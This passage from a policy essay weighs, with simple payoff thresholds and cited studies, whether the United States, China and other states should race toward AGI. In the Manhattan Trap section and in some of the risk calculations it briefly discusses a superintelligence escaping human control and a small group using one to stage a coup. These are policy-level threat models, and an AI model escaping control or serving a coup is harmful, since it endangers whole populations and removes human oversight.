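Below the threshold, two outcomes are stable, one in which both countries go slowly and one in which both accelerate. A government that is sure its rival is accelerating expects to bear the shared cost, c, whatever it does, so any benefit from being first gives it a reason to race, even at a very low p. This holds because one accelerating country creates all the danger in the model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might create more. If a second racer added half of c, the threshold would be about 8 per cent.

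If the sceptical arguments are right, B, the follower's payoff, is higher. Abraham and colleagues say a follower might gain so much from the leader's efforts that coming second would be better than coming first. B would then be larger than A, and neither country would have a reason to hurry. Their model assumes that both governments see the same benefits and risks, which is doubtful for Washington and Beijing.

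Racing can also provoke a cautious rival to race. Suppose a rival that is not trying hard for AGI has a 10 per cent chance of getting it alone, and an American crash programme frightens it into starting its own, which raises that chance to 25 per cent. Then q is −0.15, and racing cannot be worthwhile however decisive AGI would be.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief that makes racing attractive also makes it dangerous. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, and might attack data centres or chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited.

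They see three ways to avoid this, none of which helps much. If rivals had not noticed how important superintelligence was, the United States would have nobody to race. If it tried to keep its project secret, its use of electricity, equipment and researchers would probably give it away. If a rival held back because it expected to win, the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety work.

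In the rule, C rises with p because a more decisive technology gives rivals more reason to attack. If C is 5 + 15p, the threshold for racing rises from 17 to 33 per cent. If C is 5 + 30p, racing is never rational. Strictly, the danger of attack depends on the rival's estimate of p, which may differ from the racing state's.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about losing control. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers would be extraordinarily dangerous if it escaped. To be decisive, it would also have to outdo every rival's AI. That would probably require a fast takeoff, when the AI would be hardest to control. A third danger is that, even if the United States won the race, the few people in charge of such an AI could stage a coup and end the democracy the country was trying to protect. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign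 armies.

Their own example shows that racing can still be rational for a state that puts its survival first. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. It goes ahead because that risk is lower. But the example assumes that a Chinese superintelligence would be decisive if it stayed under control. Suppose instead that the Chinese system had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and, if it didn't, a chance p of being decisive. Holding back would then carry a risk of 2 + 18p per cent, and the United States should go ahead only if p were above 44 per cent.

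Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that neither race but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, both get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. The threshold is this low because the illustration puts a generous value on mutual restraint. If restraint were worth 3 to each side, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

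Verification could provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, whereas Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could tell military from civilian AI. The United States and China are still far from letting inspectors in, though according to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

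*The Manhattan Trap* does not rule out every reason to race. An American official might put p at 20 per cent while believing that Beijing puts it at 2 per cent. Racing would then be unlikely to provoke an attack soon, and might protect the United States if Beijing later raised its estimate.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about cooperation. In his simplest model of the United States and China, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology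 to others.

Models by Root and by Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments may keep racing even if they doubt that AGI would be decisive. To stop, they also need to fear the technology itself and know that their rivals fear it too.

### Racing as insurance

Aschenbrenner argues for racing anyway in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, because a "healthy lead" would give democracies a "margin of error" during the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence. He also thinks that only American leadership could bring about an agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading.

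Someone who doubts that AGI would be decisive could still accept this as an argument for insurance, because domination would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for p would fall below 2 per cent.

But a larger D usually brings a larger C, because racing creates catastrophic risks too. If racing adds m to the chance of losing control of AI, and losing control is as bad as domination, racing can be worthwhile only if p is greater than m ÷ q, whatever the value of D. If racing adds five percentage points of risk and q is 0.3, the threshold is 17 per cent again. The case for racing as insurance therefore depends on racing adding much less than five points of risk.

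A margin of error also helps only if the leader uses it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader. In a simplified version, the leader makes one month of ordinary progress each month, the follower's own research adds 0.4 months, and learning closes 10 per cent of the gap. The gap then stays at six months. If the leader stopped to work on safety, the follower would catch up in about nine months. If the leader had leaked half as much, so that learning closed only 5 per cent of the gap each month, its lead would have settled at a year and it could stop for about 18 months before the follower caught up.

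These pauses are useful, but a leader has to be willing to take them. To give up its lead, it would have to trust its rival to be careful, and it raced because it lacked that trust. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might race and lose.

### Preparing instead of racing

A state can also spend money on surviving a rival's AGI. Frelinger and Mueller propose this strategy for the United States and call it AGI Rideout. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

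On a RAND (2026) podcast, Mueller compares the coming years to shooting the rapids, where the crew cannot control the current and much of the task is to survive. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could disarm them. By the late 1960s, their nuclear forces were much more likely to survive one, so leaders had more time to decide and crises became less intense. Frelinger says that Rideout would similarly give leaders time.

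Resilience can be the better choice at moderate values of p. Suppose again that a rival has a 40 per cent chance of getting AGI alone if the state follows and 10 per cent if it races, and that racing costs 5. A third option is to follow and spend 2 on resilience, which halves the chance that the rival's AGI would be decisive.

| Choice | Expected loss, including costs | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
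| Follow and do nothing more | 40p | Below 10% |
| Follow and build resilience | 20p + 2 | Between 10% and 30% |
| Race | 10p + 5 | Above 30% |

Once resilience is available, the threshold for racing rises from 17 to 30 per cent. The result depends on how much safety the state can buy for 2, and nobody has tested whether such measures would work against AGI. But backup power, repaired software and hidden missiles are useful against weaker AI too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that about 80 officials and experts who met at the US Capitol in September 2025 agreed that "no-regrets" steps of this kind, which are useful whenever AGI arrives, are important. Several participants doubted that a traditional "Manhattan Project for AI" was the right model.

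*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, argues that whether to follow or race should depend on how far AI progresses and how easily others can catch up. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive and justify enormous spending on the most advanced models. If AI becomes very good at mathematics and coding but stays weak at judgement and physical work, adoption deserves priority.

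### Who can afford to follow

The value of p differs between states because a leader that could dominate Brazil might be unable to dominate Russia. The value of q also differs because few states could change who builds AGI first. This table uses invented values, with D at 100 and C at 5 throughout.

| State | p | q | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear power with a leading AI industry | 10% | 0.3 | 17% |
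| Nuclear power with a small arsenal and little AI industry | 30% | 0.02 | 250% |
| State with no nuclear weapons and little AI industry | 60% | 0.01 | 500% |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that racing can't be worthwhile. The large nuclear power can safely follow because its secure second strike protects it if it is wrong about its rival's AI. The state without nuclear weapons has the most to fear from a dominant leader, but it follows because it has no real chance of winning.

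The difficulty of conquest might give some protection to a state without nuclear weapons. Besides the American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan, Mateusz cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders. But other governments have little to gain from the island and mostly leave it alone. A leading state that wanted a country's minerals or ports, or an end to its AI projects, might get its way through threats, without having to govern the country.

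An alliance with a nuclear power offers more protection, although the ally might not risk nuclear war over a cyberattack or a seized island. A group of states, such as the members of the European Union, could also pool their money and chips to raise q. Others could try to make themselves hard to replace as suppliers. Building nuclear weapons would be the most dangerous response. It would take most states years and might provoke the attack they feared.

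Following is safe only for a state that can adopt new technology quickly, because slow adoption adds to the delay it has already accepted by following. The Cipher Brief notes that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier. A delay that long would exceed the United States' present lead over China.

### Why China puts adoption first

Of the great powers, China comes closest to having chosen to follow. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent AI adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese leaders may doubt that AGI would be decisive, lack the chips to race, or want other things from AI.

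Much of the evidence for doubt is about when AGI will arrive. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced AGI is imminent and think today's methods will probably not be enough to reach it. A government that shared this view but believed AGI would be decisive might follow for now and race later.

One Chinese view implies a low p. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology much like electricity, as Kai-Fu Lee did in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and according to American Affairs it is perhaps the most influential view in China. Other people in China expect AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, an approach mentioned in the latest five-year plan. Supporters of that approach could favour heavy investment in robots and factories whether or not they thought AGI would be decisive.

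Some Chinese military writers take seriously the possibility that AGI would be decisive. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the armed forces' first large-scale computer wargame. Rong and Hu think that countries once exaggerated the promise of cyberweapons, but they expect AGI to be different because it would speed up science and technology as a whole. They predict autonomous weapons that favour the attacker, which could make striking first the best defence. They ask whether a much weaker side would get any chance to act, and urge readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

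Rong and Hu also agree with the sceptics that AGI could not remove uncertainty from war and might make leaders overconfident. They add that it would deter an enemy much less if humans kept the authority to fire. Their article appeared in the newspaper's military forum and is not a statement of policy, although editors check that the newspaper's contents fit official positions. Chinese military writing on AI has since turned mostly to practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

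Policy documents are harder to interpret because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu avoid the problem by using the English abbreviation. Some Western claims that Beijing has secretly made AGI central to its strategy rely on passages where the term could mean either.

A shortage of chips partly explains China's behaviour. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that China's AI industry talks less about AGI than Silicon Valley does, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories are held back by a lack of computing power rather than a lack of talent, though it competes with them and supports the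 export controls that keep chips from them.

In the rule, a shortage of chips makes q small and C large. If racing would lower the chance of an American monopoly on AGI by only 5 percentage points and cost China 10, the threshold for p would be 200 per cent, so Beijing would follow even if it were certain that AGI would be decisive. We can therefore infer very little about its estimate of p from its decision to follow.

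The chip shortage cannot fully explain China's focus on AI adoption. China launched a similar plan called "Internet Plus" in 2015, years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. The Wire China describes AI adoption as a way to move the economy away from low-cost exports. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robots both to limited chips and capital and to Beijing's own priorities.

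China's restraint towards the United States might be better evidence of what Beijing believes. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already been more destabilising. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American laboratories were predicting, he would find that lead "nearly intolerable". Xi's apparent calm suggests that he does not fully believe the predictions. But he may also think that a lead of a few months is too short to matter, or that China can steal what it needs.

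AGI is nonetheless becoming a higher priority for Beijing, according to CNAS. The evidence that China has other aims and too few chips is considerably stronger than the evidence that its leaders think AGI would not be decisive. China might therefore start racing if chips became plentiful or if its leaders decided that AGI was close. An American crash programme could help persuade them that AGI was close.
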